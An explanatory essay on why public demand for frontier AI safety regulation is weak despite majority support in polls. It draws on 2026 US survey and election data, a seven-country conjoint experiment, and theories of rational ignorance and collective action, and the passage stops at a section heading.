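# Why public demand for AI safety regulation is weak: information, collective action and party competition

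## What it means for the public to demand AI safety rules

Public demand for AI safety regulation is the pressure ordinary people put on governments to control the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). This demand looks strong in polls. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviewed surveys from around the world and found that support for regulating AI consistently outweighed opposition. In October 2022, for instance, 71% of respondents worldwide disagreed with the statement that AI regulation is not needed. Demand has looked much weaker at elections. Before the US midterms of November 2026, fewer than 1% of voters named AI and data centers (buildings full of computers that run AI systems) as the most important issue in their vote for Congress, according to a New York Times/Siena poll cited in the Cato Institute's *Three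 Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026).

Commentators drew opposite lessons from that election, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI, since more than half of those in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concluded that AI was on many voters' minds but did not define the election for them. Both conclusions are based on real numbers, but those numbers measure different things, and much of the dispute over whether the public "demands" AI rules is about what "demand" means.

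### Four meanings of demand

The weakest sense of public demand is a *preference*, what a person says they favour when asked. In a September 2023 survey cited by Dreksler and colleagues, 60% of British respondents said that their government was doing too little to regulate AI. Answering took little effort, and some had probably not thought about the matter before the pollster raised it. Worry about AI is even vaguer, because a person can be worried and still oppose every bill before Congress. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans thought in September 2026 that AI was developing "too fast".

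*Salience* is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues. Someone can hold a firm preference on an issue and still give it no weight when voting. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their midterm vote, compared with 84% for the economy. That 44% is a high estimate of AI's salience, because respondents could call any number of the 16 issues very important. When the Times and Siena asked for a single top issue, almost nobody chose AI.

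A *vote that turns on the issue* is one that the voter would have cast differently, or not at all, if the candidates had taken different positions on AI. Exit polls do not quite measure this. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, but a lifelong Democrat can give that answer and still vote as she always has. Ballot measures come closer because voters decide a single question without choosing a candidate. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counted 41 local measures on data centers in November 2026, most of them proposing bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning, and the side opposed to data centers won all but two. However, the Cato Institute points out that 21 of the successful measures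 were in Ohio, and that some measures only regulated zoning or required approval for new sites. People who vote against a data center may also never switch candidates over the issue.

*Costly action* means giving money, volunteering, organising, or doing anything else that takes more time, effort or money than answering a survey or voting. AP reported that in early December 2026 a group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, which it modelled on the 1980s campaign for a nuclear freeze. Some people cared enough to pay for the campaign, but it is harder to tell how many, because a sum of that size can come from thousands of small donors or from two or three rich ones.

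A preference becomes *effective demand* when a politician would gain votes, money or volunteers by heeding it, or lose them by ignoring it. Salience makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The claim that public demand for AI safety rules is weak only makes sense if it refers to effective demand, because there is little serious doubt that majorities support such rules in polls.

### What frontier safety rules are

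*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier safety rules* are binding duties on the companies that develop those models, such as testing them before release, undergoing outside audits and reporting incidents. The rules are meant to prevent large harms, such as cyberattacks that an AI system carries out without authorisation or the loss of human control over AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes one such proposal, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The bill would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, which excludes nearly every company that only uses AI and most that build it.

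AP lists other ideas being discussed in Congress, including federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and a "kill switch" that a company would have to maintain so that it could stop its own systems after a breach. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence. His bill would forbid a product, while the other proposals would set conditions for making one. Irreplaceable's freeze is closer to his position. Someone who wants audits may well reject a ban, so support for one is poor evidence of support for the other.

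Much of what people call AI regulation has little to do with AI safety rules. Rules on deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video of real people) apply to those who make or host them. Rules on children's chatbots apply to companies that offer a chat product to minors. Laws about jobs may not apply to AI companies at all. Extending unemployment benefits, for example, is a way to compensate workers, and Dreksler and colleagues describe research across 24 countries in which people who worried about automation were more likely to support such compensation. Data center rules apply to builders and cover electricity prices, water and land. Representative Greg Landsman's No Harm Data Centers Act, one of the bills that Crowell & Moring describe, would force data centers to pay the full cost of their energy and infrastructure demands. A developer could comply with it and still release an untested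 model, and a county that bans a data center doesn't stop a company from training that model in the next county. Voters do connect data centers with their views on AI, though. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that people who see AI doing more harm than good oppose having a data center in their community.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, drew roughly this boundary at a panel in December 2026. He wanted states to keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to take on catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). His own Utah bill blurs the boundary, because it would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents.

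Polls on "AI regulation" are therefore hard to interpret, because a respondent who says yes may have any of these rules in mind. According to AP's summary, the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to protect children, prevent electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate Americans on using AI. Congress could do all of this, and please many people who want AI regulated, without imposing any frontier safety duties on anyone.

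Even when pollsters ask only about frontier safety rules, the support they find may well depend on which danger the question mentions. These rules are meant to deal with both AI hacking and human extinction. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Dreksler and colleagues, whose team built a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI, warn that simple differences in terminology can produce vastly different answers.

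### The law in late 2026

Binding frontier safety rules exist, but they are patchy. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, but it does not require outside audits. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect in January 2027. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, as Keith notes. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump in September 2026, and a December 2025 executive order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act is still pending, and Trahan proposed in November to change it so that more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast. The European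 Union has gone further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach them since August 2026.

### Why salience matters to politicians

A majority in favour of a rule does not by itself give a legislator much reason to pass it. Suppose 70% of the voters in a district favour frontier safety rules and 30% oppose them, but only 2% of the supporters would switch their vote over the issue, compared with 8% of the opponents. A legislator who backs the rules then gains 1.4% of the electorate and loses 2.4%, so she does better to side with the minority. The figures are invented, but the reasoning applies to any issue. Her decision depends on how many people on each side would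 act on their view, which a poll that only counts supporters and opponents does not measure. She would weigh gains and losses of donors and volunteers in the same way.

There is evidence that law and opinion behave roughly as this reasoning predicts. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012) estimated public support in each US state for 39 policies, in areas that included abortion, health care and education, and compared the estimates with state law. States with more support for a policy were more likely to have adopted it, but the law agreed with the majority only about half the time. It agreed more often on salient issues. The study is observational, so it cannot prove that salience caused the closer match, since salient issues may differ from obscure ones in other ways. It also did not cover AI, but its findings suggest that a gap between opinion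 and law is unsurprising when a rule is popular but voters give it little weight.

Legislators may act on majority support for AI safety rules even while salience is low, because an accident or a rival's campaign could make voters care by the next election. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, and some of them may be anticipating such a shift. Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that she was more optimistic about a federal law than a year earlier, partly because the public had become more engaged. It is therefore unclear whether effective demand is still weak after the 2026 campaign, and the answer could well be different for frontier safety rules than for data centers.

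### Explanations for weak demand

One explanation is that voters know too little. A single vote almost never decides an election, so people have little reason to learn how AI companies test their models, which political scientists call rational ignorance. Another is that voters face a collective-action problem. Safer AI would benefit everyone, including people who did nothing to bring it about, so each person does better to leave the donating and organising to others. The parties may also be at fault, because voters cannot reward or punish anyone over frontier safety rules when the candidates take the same position on them or take no position. More than one of these explanations could be true of the same voter.

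On many issues, people form their views from party cues, which are signals of where their party or its leader stands. If they do the same with AI, the large majorities that favor safety rules in polls might last only until the parties take opposing sides. Politicians would then be shaping the opinion they are supposed to respond to.

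## How much voters want AI rules, and how much the issue decides their vote

In 2026 pollsters found that most Americans wanted more AI regulation, with almost every wording they tried. The share who said AI mattered to their vote ranged from less than 1% to 56%. Much of that spread comes from pollsters asking very different questions.

### Support for regulation

In February and March 2026, 65% of US adult citizens thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. These figures come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), a survey of 1,330 people. The question was about regulation in general, not a particular rule. Respondents who expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country were the most likely to say "too little" (83%), but 43% of those who expected a very positive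 impact also said so.

In May, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters how urgent it was for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 77% said extremely or very urgent. Asked what regulation should prioritize, 80% chose protecting the public interest and 19% chose promoting innovation. It is less clear that these voters wanted binding rules, because some may have been content to let companies regulate themselves. Respondents could assign responsibility for regulation to more than one group, and 54% said the tech industry should have a great deal of it, compared with 51% for the federal government.

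The AP-NORC poll that found 64% of Americans worried about the speed of AI came closer to the subject of frontier safety rules. According to Scripps News, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. But about as many said the same of protecting workers, and about half said it of promoting innovation. Respondents didn't have to rank these goals, so they could call all of them very important, including ones that conflict.

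### The seven-country experiment

In a conjoint experiment, researchers invent policy proposals that each combine several features, assign the features at random, and ask respondents to choose between two proposals at a time. They then compare how often respondents chose proposals with and without a given feature. Because the features are assigned at random, any consistent difference must come from that feature and not from the other features in the proposal.

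Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) ran an experiment of this kind in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each proposal had a purpose (protecting people from AI harms or strengthening innovation), an author (government authorities or technology firms) and a level (national or international). Each respondent made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare.

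Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to pick a proposal if its purpose was safety rather than innovation. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large. Respondents always chose between two proposals, and half of all proposals were about safety, so a 12-point gap means safety proposals won about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. This slightly understates the preference, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. In the other pairs, the safety proposal won roughly 60% of the time.

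That is a clear preference, but milder than Fox's 80% to 19%. The comparison is rough because the wording was different and the 12 points are an average over seven countries, whereas Americans were among those who preferred safety most strongly. Still, one would expect a smaller gap if some people prefer safety when a pollster asks about nothing else, but let other features of a proposal outweigh it.

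The preference for safety was modest in India, and in China it was too small to distinguish statistically from no preference. It was also weaker among respondents who had all three of a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job. Politicians probably hear more from such people than from others, so they might underestimate how much the rest of the public cares about safety relative to innovation.

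Respondents also rated each proposal on a scale from 1 to 7, and even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint. Lundgren and Tallberg take this as a sign of broad support for regulation, whatever the details. But people may instead be rating hypothetical proposals generously. Rules that technology firms develop themselves also averaged above the midpoint, and many supporters of AI regulation would hardly count those as regulation.

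### An advocacy group's forced choices

None of the experiment's three settings was about frontier AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, did ask about it directly, and its questions come closest to frontier safety rules. But the institute is an advocacy group with an interest in showing that the public wants regulation, so its choice of questions deserves more scrutiny than Pew's or Gallup's.

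Its main option would require companies to take safety and security measures for their most advanced models to prevent extreme risks, such as AI creating bioweapons or evading human control. Voters preferred this to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. When they had to choose between a ban and no rules, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no rules. When the institute asked whether government or companies should lead on standards, voters chose government by 62% to 24%, a much clearer answer than Fox got by asking about the responsibility of each separately.

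The institute was right to present the counterarguments along with the options. But its "no regulation" option placed all responsibility on users of AI, and few opponents of new rules would describe their position that way. Many would say that existing laws on fraud, negligence and product safety already apply to AI companies. A question that offered this alternative would probably have produced a smaller majority.

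The institute asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording. Support was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models, one of the more concrete duties on the list and similar to what frontier safety rules would require. This suggests that 78% is a poor guide to the support an actual bill would get. One item isn't enough to show that support falls as proposals become more specific, though, because the words "national security" may have put some people off.

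### How much AI weighs in the vote

In Pew Research Center's survey, 44% of registered voters called AI very important, which placed it 11th out of 16 issues, just behind abortion and gun policy and just ahead of the size of the federal government. The percentages for all 16 issues add up to 823, so the average registered voter called about eight of them very important. With so many issues rated that highly, a candidate has little reason to fear losing votes over AI alone.

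The exit poll gave a higher figure. In CNN's results, 23% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and 33% called them a major factor, for the combined 56% that Crowell & Moring cited. On a similar question, about nine in ten voters called the cost of living a major factor, and about as many said the same of corruption (CBS News, 2026). When voters had to pick a single issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

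CNN, NBC and CBS each reported that AI and data centers weighed heavily with more than half of voters. These are probably not three independent findings, because the research company SSRS conducts a Voter Poll for the national news organisations, and each network can report the same result under its own name. The poll combines interviews at polling places with phone, text, postal and online responses.

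Very few people name AI when they can choose only one top issue. In July 2026, Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) found that 28% of likely voters named threats to democracy as their top issue, 27% the economy, 16% immigration and 13% healthcare, which left 16% for all other issues combined. These figures can change quickly. A month earlier, 18% had named threats to democracy and 38% the economy. AI's low ranking in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how it would rank after a serious accident.

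Gallup (2026) asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words rather than choosing from a list, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories. *Most Important Problem* has no separate category for AI. The nearest one, "Advancement of computers/technology", stayed at 1% or below in every month from April to September 2026. These figures don't cover the last weeks of the campaign, so they would miss any rise in concern then.

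| What respondents had to do | Pollster | Result for AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Say how much "AI and data centers" affected their vote | Exit poll (CNN) | 56% crucial or major factor |
| Rate each of 16 issues | Pew Research Center | 44% very important |
| Choose the most important issue in their vote | New York Times/Siena | Less than 1% |
| Name the country's biggest problem, without a list | Gallup | 1% or less, for computers and technology |

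### Why the results disagree

All four results could be accurate. A voter might worry most about her grocery bills, then about corruption, and then about AI. She would count towards the 56% in the exit poll and probably towards Pew's 44%, but she would tell Gallup that the biggest problem is the cost of living. If most people who care about AI are like her, AI will look like a major issue in one poll and a negligible one in another, even if nobody has changed their mind.

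None of these questions measures how many people would switch their vote over AI. The voter in the example might switch if she saw no difference between the candidates on prices and corruption, even though AI is only her third concern. The share of people who would switch could therefore be larger than the share who put AI first, but it is almost certainly smaller than the share who call AI a major factor.

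The exit poll question also doesn't measure which direction AI influenced people's votes. CBS News found that voters who think AI will help society are more open to having a data center nearby, and some of them presumably voted for candidates who welcomed the industry. The 56% would include those voters. And because the pollsters asked about AI by name after a campaign in which several candidates had talked about data centers, some people may have called it a factor mainly because the question reminded them of it.

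Open questions understate concern about AI, because people mention only what comes to mind first. They may also describe a worry about AI in other words. A truck driver who fears that self-driving trucks will replace him might answer "jobs", and Gallup would have no reason to count him under technology. The true share of Americans who see some effect of AI as the country's biggest problem is probably higher than 1%, but nothing suggests that it is close to 44%.

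One weakness of questions about preferences is agreement bias, the tendency of some respondents to agree with a statement whatever it says. Lundgren and Tallberg's measure of overall support, for instance, is susceptible to this bias because they asked how far people agreed that "AI requires regulation". The AI Policy Institute's results are also consistent with agreement bias. Between 82% and 86% of voters agreed with each of its three statements about controlling AI, such as one calling for a guaranteed off switch, while none of its eight questions on federal oversight got above 78%. The statements and the questions covered different topics, so agreement bias may explain only part of the difference.

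Support also depends on the alternative. When the institute asked voters whether they would ban a local data center, 57% chose the ban over a data center with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% chose it over one with mandatory safeguards. Most polls on AI regulation don't mention an alternative, so respondents have to imagine one, and different people may imagine very different ones.

The polls differ on which age group is most concerned. In the Fox poll, 84% of voters aged 65 and over thought that regulating AI was urgent, compared with 69% of those under 30. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. But in the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 expressed more concern than people aged 60 and over. Perhaps young people dislike the speed of AI development but doubt that regulation would help,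 or perhaps the samples differed. Either way, it would be a mistake to treat "concern about AI" as one attitude that every poll measures a little differently.

### How little the polls reveal about frontier safety rules

The most quoted result of 2026, the exit poll's 56%, is one of the hardest to interpret because the question combined AI with data centers. A voter who wanted lower electricity bills and one who wanted independent audits of frontier models would both have said yes. Commentators emphasized the half that suited their argument. Reason wrote that a majority of voters had called data centers a top issue, while Lau and colleagues saw a possible mandate on AI.

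An August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults gives some evidence of what the data center half of the question meant to people. The researchers asked respondents to explain in their own words why they opposed data centers. They report in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that 28% mentioned environmental damage, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. One of these respondents wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale, which is close to the idea behind testing before release. But people can distrust an industry for many other reasons, so 13% is probably too high an estimate of how many opponents of data centers had AI safety in mind.

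This may underestimate the role of safety. Some people may oppose a data center because they have no other way to act on a fear of AI, and then cite water use because it sounds more respectable at a zoning meeting. The connection CBS News found between views of AI and views of data centers is consistent with this, but it could also arise because people who dislike AI are more willing to believe bad things about data centers. The exit poll doesn't show which explanation is right.

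Pew avoids the problem by asking about data centers separately, but "artificial intelligence" as an election issue still covers jobs, schools, deepfakes and chatbots for children. A Republican who wants the government to leave AI companies alone so that they can outcompete China could also call it very important. The AI Policy Institute described the dangers and duties much more precisely, but its forced-choice questions measured what voters prefer, not whether the issue would decide their vote. None of these polls both describes frontier safety rules well and measures their salience. Questions that present voters with hypothetical candidates could narrow this gap, although people may be more willing to choose a candidate over AI in a survey than in an election.

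Fewer than 1% of voters in the Times/Siena poll put AI and data centers combined first, so fewer than 1% put frontier safety rules first. There is no similar upper limit on how many rank the rules second or third but might still switch their vote over them.

### Whether demand is still weak

"Weak" seems a fair description of effective demand in 2024 and 2025. Majorities already favoured regulation in the surveys that Dreksler and colleagues reviewed, but politicians had little reason to think they would lose a seat by ignoring them. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, treats the midterms as the first big election in which AI mattered. But there is little direct evidence of how important AI was to voters in 2024 and 2025. Pew Research Center compares the importance of several issues in 2026 with their importance in 2022, but gives no earlier figure for AI. Demand may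 have been weak, or it may have been stronger than anyone noticed because no candidate had tried to use it.

After November 2026 the claim needs to be narrower, because it no longer describes AI and data centers taken together. Candidates have to think about an issue that 23% of voters call crucial, even if many of those voters would have supported the same party anyway. Chow reports that opposition to data centers helped shape key races. Demand for frontier safety rules may well have grown too, but no poll or result from the election shows that it became strong enough to make a politician lose votes.

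Weak demand is also less of an obstacle when few people oppose regulation. In the Annenberg survey, 65% of people thought there was too little regulation and 8% thought there was too much. Suppose a legislator votes for new rules, and everyone in the first group approves while everyone in the second objects. She breaks even if those who approve are about one-eighth as likely to switch to her as those who object are to switch away from her. If a quarter of those who object would switch away, she needs only about 3% of those who approve to switch to her.

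The real odds are worse than this, because some people who want more regulation would not support a particular bill, and opponents can gain support once they have a specific bill to attack. Companies that oppose a bill but lack votes can also spend money to fight it. In 2026, though, such spending was less effective than many had expected. Chow found that pro-AI super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, struggled to turn their spending into victories.

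## The view that voters know too little about AI risk

Many people who want stricter AI rules think the main obstacle is ignorance. In their view, the majorities who support regulation in polls are sincere, but most voters have only a vague sense of the danger. These voters don't know that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, or that a bill on frontier models is before Congress. If they knew more, the argument goes, they would care more, and politicians would start to worry about losing their votes.

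Americans know little about politics in general, which makes this view plausible. The law professor Ilya Somin gave examples in the essay that opened a 2013 debate, Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. A fight over Obamacare had just shut down the federal government, yet 44% of the public did not realise that Obamacare was still the law. In a 2006 survey, only 42% could name the three branches of government. If so many people missed facts like these, few can have noticed the FRONTIER Act. Somin thinks people miss them because they have little reason to learn, not because they are stupid. This argument goes back to the economist Anthony Downs.

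### What an informed vote is worth

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Downs observed that a voter enjoys the benefits of a well-informed electorate even if she knows nothing herself, and cannot produce those benefits alone. In a passage that Cafe Hayek (2017) reprints, he concluded that each person "is motivated to shirk his share of the costs" of becoming informed. This is the idea of rational ignorance, and a simple formula captures it. Learning pays only if

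p × B > c

where p is the chance that her vote decides the election, B is the difference in value to her between the candidates' policies, and c is what it costs her to learn about them. Downs called B the "party differential": the difference between what a voter gets from the party in power and what she would have got from its rival.

Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated the chance (p) that one vote would decide the 2008 presidential election. For each state, they multiplied the chance that a candidate would need the state to win the electoral college by the chance that the state's vote would be tied if so. The average was about 1 in 60 million. It was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, where a single vote was most likely to matter.

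Suppose that one candidate's AI policy is worth $10,000 more to a voter than the other's (B). This figure is invented but not absurd. US regulators value a statistical life at more than $10 million, so by their standards, cutting one person's risk of death by one in a thousand is worth at least $10,000. If the chance that her vote decides the election (p) is 1 in 60 million, p × B is about one-sixtieth of a cent. If she values her time at $20 an hour, a minute of reading costs her 33 cents, about 2,000 times as much.

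Even in swing states, Gelman (2016) put p no higher than about 1 in a million in that year's presidential election, which would make an informed vote worth one cent. In Oklahoma or Wyoming, p was effectively zero. These figures still overstate the value of learning, because information is useful only to a voter who would otherwise have picked the wrong candidate. If reading about AI has a one in ten chance of changing her vote for the better, its value is roughly a tenth of these figures.

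### Counting the benefits to everyone

So far the voter has cared only about herself. If she also cares about other people, she should count their gains too, since frontier safety rules are supposed to protect everybody. With a gain of $10,000 for each of about 340 million Americans, B becomes $3.4 trillion and p × B about $57,000, far more than the $200 that ten hours of study cost her. The study would still be worthwhile if the better policy were worth only $36 per person.

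This result does not depend much on the size of the country, because as the number of voters grows, p falls roughly in proportion and the total benefit rises in proportion, so their product stays about the same. Andrew Gelman made this argument in a post that appears in Naked Capitalism's *Voting is Rational After All* (2008). *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) describes a short proof by the philosopher Toby Ord that p cannot be much lower than 1 divided by the number of voters, provided that the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak and the election is not a foregone conclusion. The proof covers elections with a single level, so it does not apply directly to the electoral college. It does apply to a contested House race, but one seat out of 435 rarely decides whether a bill passes.

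Somin replies, in Cato Unbound's *Why Ignorant Voting is Rational* (2013), that most people are only mildly altruistic. Mild altruism can justify the small effort of voting without justifying the much larger effort of studying policy. Somin had already argued in *Knowledge about Ignorance* (2006) that it is often rational to vote and irrational to become well informed. To test this argument with the example above, suppose that voting takes one hour ($20), that study takes ten ($200), and that the voter gives each fellow citizen's gain some fraction of the weight she gives her own.

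| Weight on another citizen's gain | p × B | Worth voting ($20)? | Worth studying ($200)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Less than a cent | No | No |
| 0.1% | $57 | Yes | No |
| 1% | $567 | Yes | Yes |
| 100% | About $57,000 | Yes | Yes |

Somin's position is consistent, but in this example it requires voters' concern for strangers to be between about 0.035% and 0.35% of their concern for themselves. If studying has only a one in ten chance of improving a voter's choice, the upper limit rises to about 3.5%, and it seems quite possible that many real people fall below that.

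Gelman's post also contains a point that supports Somin's argument. The benefit people expect for society can determine how they vote even if they misjudge it. Someone who wrongly believes that her party will save the country has as much reason to turn out as someone who is right, and may see no need to check. Altruism therefore explains why people vote better than it motivates them to study the issues.

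### When candidates agree

If both candidates have the same AI policy, B is zero for AI, and multiplying it by 340 million still gives zero. A voter could read every bill and every company's safety report, and it wouldn't help her choose between the candidates. She could use the knowledge to lobby or donate, but then she has the free-rider's reason to leave the work to others. So even a survey that found voters completely ignorant of AI policy would not prove that ignorance causes weak demand. Voters might be ignorant because the candidates' AI policies don't differ.

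Downs's formula also has trouble explaining why voters follow some issues more closely than others, since one vote is no more likely to decide an election about abortion than one about AI. Matějka and Tabellini (2020) offer an answer with a mathematical model in *Electoral Competition with Rationally Inattentive Voters*. In the model, voters decide how much effort to put into following each policy, and candidates, who care only about winning, cater to attentive voters. Voters watch the taxes and transfers aimed at their own group, because everyone else opposes favours to that group and candidates are likely to give it less than it wants. They put minimal effort into following public goods that benefit everyone, because they expect candidates to supply roughly the right amount. Candidates then supply too little of these goods, since few people would notice an improvement.

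Protection from an AI catastrophe looks like a public good of this kind, and the model would explain why people who favour it hardly follow the issue. But the model also assumes that voters trust candidates to get protection about right, and they do not seem to, since most people in the Annenberg survey thought there was too little regulation.

### Whether voters choose to be ignorant

The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman doubts that voters make any such calculation. In Cato Unbound (2013), he argues that most people have never asked themselves whether their vote could be decisive, and that even economists didn't work this out until 1957. In his essay there, *Rational Ignorance Can't Explain Voter Behavior*, he prefers the term "radical" ignorance, by which he means that people who don't know the value of what they are missing have no reason to look for it. He adds that the internet has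 made political information almost free, so ignorance should have declined if cost were the problem.

Somin replies in Cato Unbound that people take more care over buying a car or a laptop than over politics, probably because they sense which decisions they actually control. He also thinks much ignorance is too glaring to be accidental. Many voters who call the economy the top issue don't know whether it is growing, though they must realise that this matters. Matějka and Tabellini point out that even when information is free, as on the internet, absorbing it still takes effort.

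If Friedman is right, telling voters that there is no federal law on frontier models could change their priorities, because they hadn't known there was anything to learn. If Somin is right, most of them won't bother to take it in. AI may fit Friedman's view better than the economy does, because voters know that growth matters in an election, but many have probably never wondered who tests an AI model before its release.

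### Beliefs that cost nothing to hold

The economist Bryan Caplan extended the argument from missing knowledge to false beliefs in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). A voter who misjudges a policy loses almost nothing by it, unlike a buyer who misjudges a used car, because her vote was not going to change the policy anyway. She can therefore believe whatever is comfortable and ignore evidence against it, which Caplan calls rational irrationality. In his Cato Unbound essay, Somin compares people who behave this way to sports fans, who follow their team closely and side with it on every refereeing decision.

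This might happen with AI risk. A libertarian may dismiss the risk because taking it seriously would mean accepting more regulation. Someone with Nvidia shares in her pension has a slight financial reason to think AI is safe, and a slight reason is enough when she loses nothing by being wrong. Others may keep quiet about extinction, or stop believing in it, because their friends would find it odd. Heads of AI companies and senior senators are in a different position, because their decisions could affect the outcome and a mistake could do great harm to them as well as to others.

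However, the argument could equally explain why voters might overestimate AI risk. A voter who believes that AI will kill everyone loses just as little by being wrong, and that belief may appeal to people who already dislike technology billionaires. Rational irrationality therefore predicts that voters will believe what comforts them or suits their loyalties, which need not mean underestimating AI risk. It also predicts that good evidence will move them less than campaigners hope.

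### Why AI is hard to judge

Even voters who want to judge AI policy carefully would find it difficult. To decide whether mandatory testing is a good idea, they might want to know what the tests can detect, and whether a model that behaves well in a test will behave the same way afterwards. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, argue that this technical complexity makes it hard for the public to take part in AI policy, leaving it open to capture by vested interests.

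Voters can defer to experts on many technical subjects, but AI experts disagree about the most basic question, which is whether AI could wipe out humanity. Geoffrey Hinton thinks it could, and Yann LeCun thinks such fears are misplaced. The two shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on the methods behind modern AI, so a voter with no technical training can hardly settle the question by comparing their credentials.

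A voter also cannot look up how often the worst outcomes have happened, as she could with car crashes, because some of the disasters that frontier safety rules are meant to prevent have never occurred. A reasonable person could take the absence of a disaster as a sign that the risk is small, or that AI is not yet capable enough to cause one.

### What predicts support for regulation

The simplest version of the ignorance view implies that people who know more about AI policy are more likely to want regulation. There is little sign of this in a German telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. About 90% thought that there should be legal requirements for AI, but only 23% had heard of the EU's planned rules. (A study in three countries also found low knowledge.)

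In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed the German answers with a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which answers depend on which others. Interest in AI was the best predictor of awareness of the EU rules. In the model, 40% of very interested people had heard of them, compared with 7% of those with no interest. This is what we would expect if people learn about policy because they enjoy the subject, rather than to vote well. But awareness accounted for only 0.3% of the variation in support for legal requirements, compared with 13.4% for voting intention and 12.3% for having recently seen or heard about AI in the media.

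With 90% in favour, there was little variation for awareness to explain. Only 8% said they didn't know whether the EU rules were appropriate, which may be more revealing. Most of those who gave a verdict must have been judging rules they had not heard of before the interview, perhaps from a short description. We can learn something about their general attitude from their answers, but probably not much about their opinion of the AI Act.

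In April and May 2021, O'Shaughnessy's team surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 students who were finishing a graduate course in AI. On a five-point scale, the two groups' support for government regulation differed by only 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. The students were far more optimistic about AI, and also younger, richer and mostly male, so these differences could be hiding an effect of knowledge. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that technical education would by itself create demand for rules.

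Values were better predictors of the public's support for regulation. Demographic characteristics and expected benefits explained about 8% of the variation in support, and the figure rose to 20% when O'Shaughnessy and colleagues added four values (individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and distrust of new technology). Expecting to benefit from AI made almost no difference, since leaving it out lowered the figure by only one point. But the model did not include knowledge of AI, and 80% of the variation remained unexplained, so knowledge may matter more than these results suggest. Few of the adults surveyed held strong opinions about whether AI would benefit them, which is closer to ignorance than to the confident bias that Caplan describes. However, the survey predates ChatGPT, and many have probably become more confident since.

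Both studies measured preferences but not salience, meaning how much people care about the issue. Someone who already favours regulation might care about it more after learning what could go wrong, in which case the ignorance view would still hold. Only experiments that give people information can show whether this happens.

### Whether voters need to know much at all

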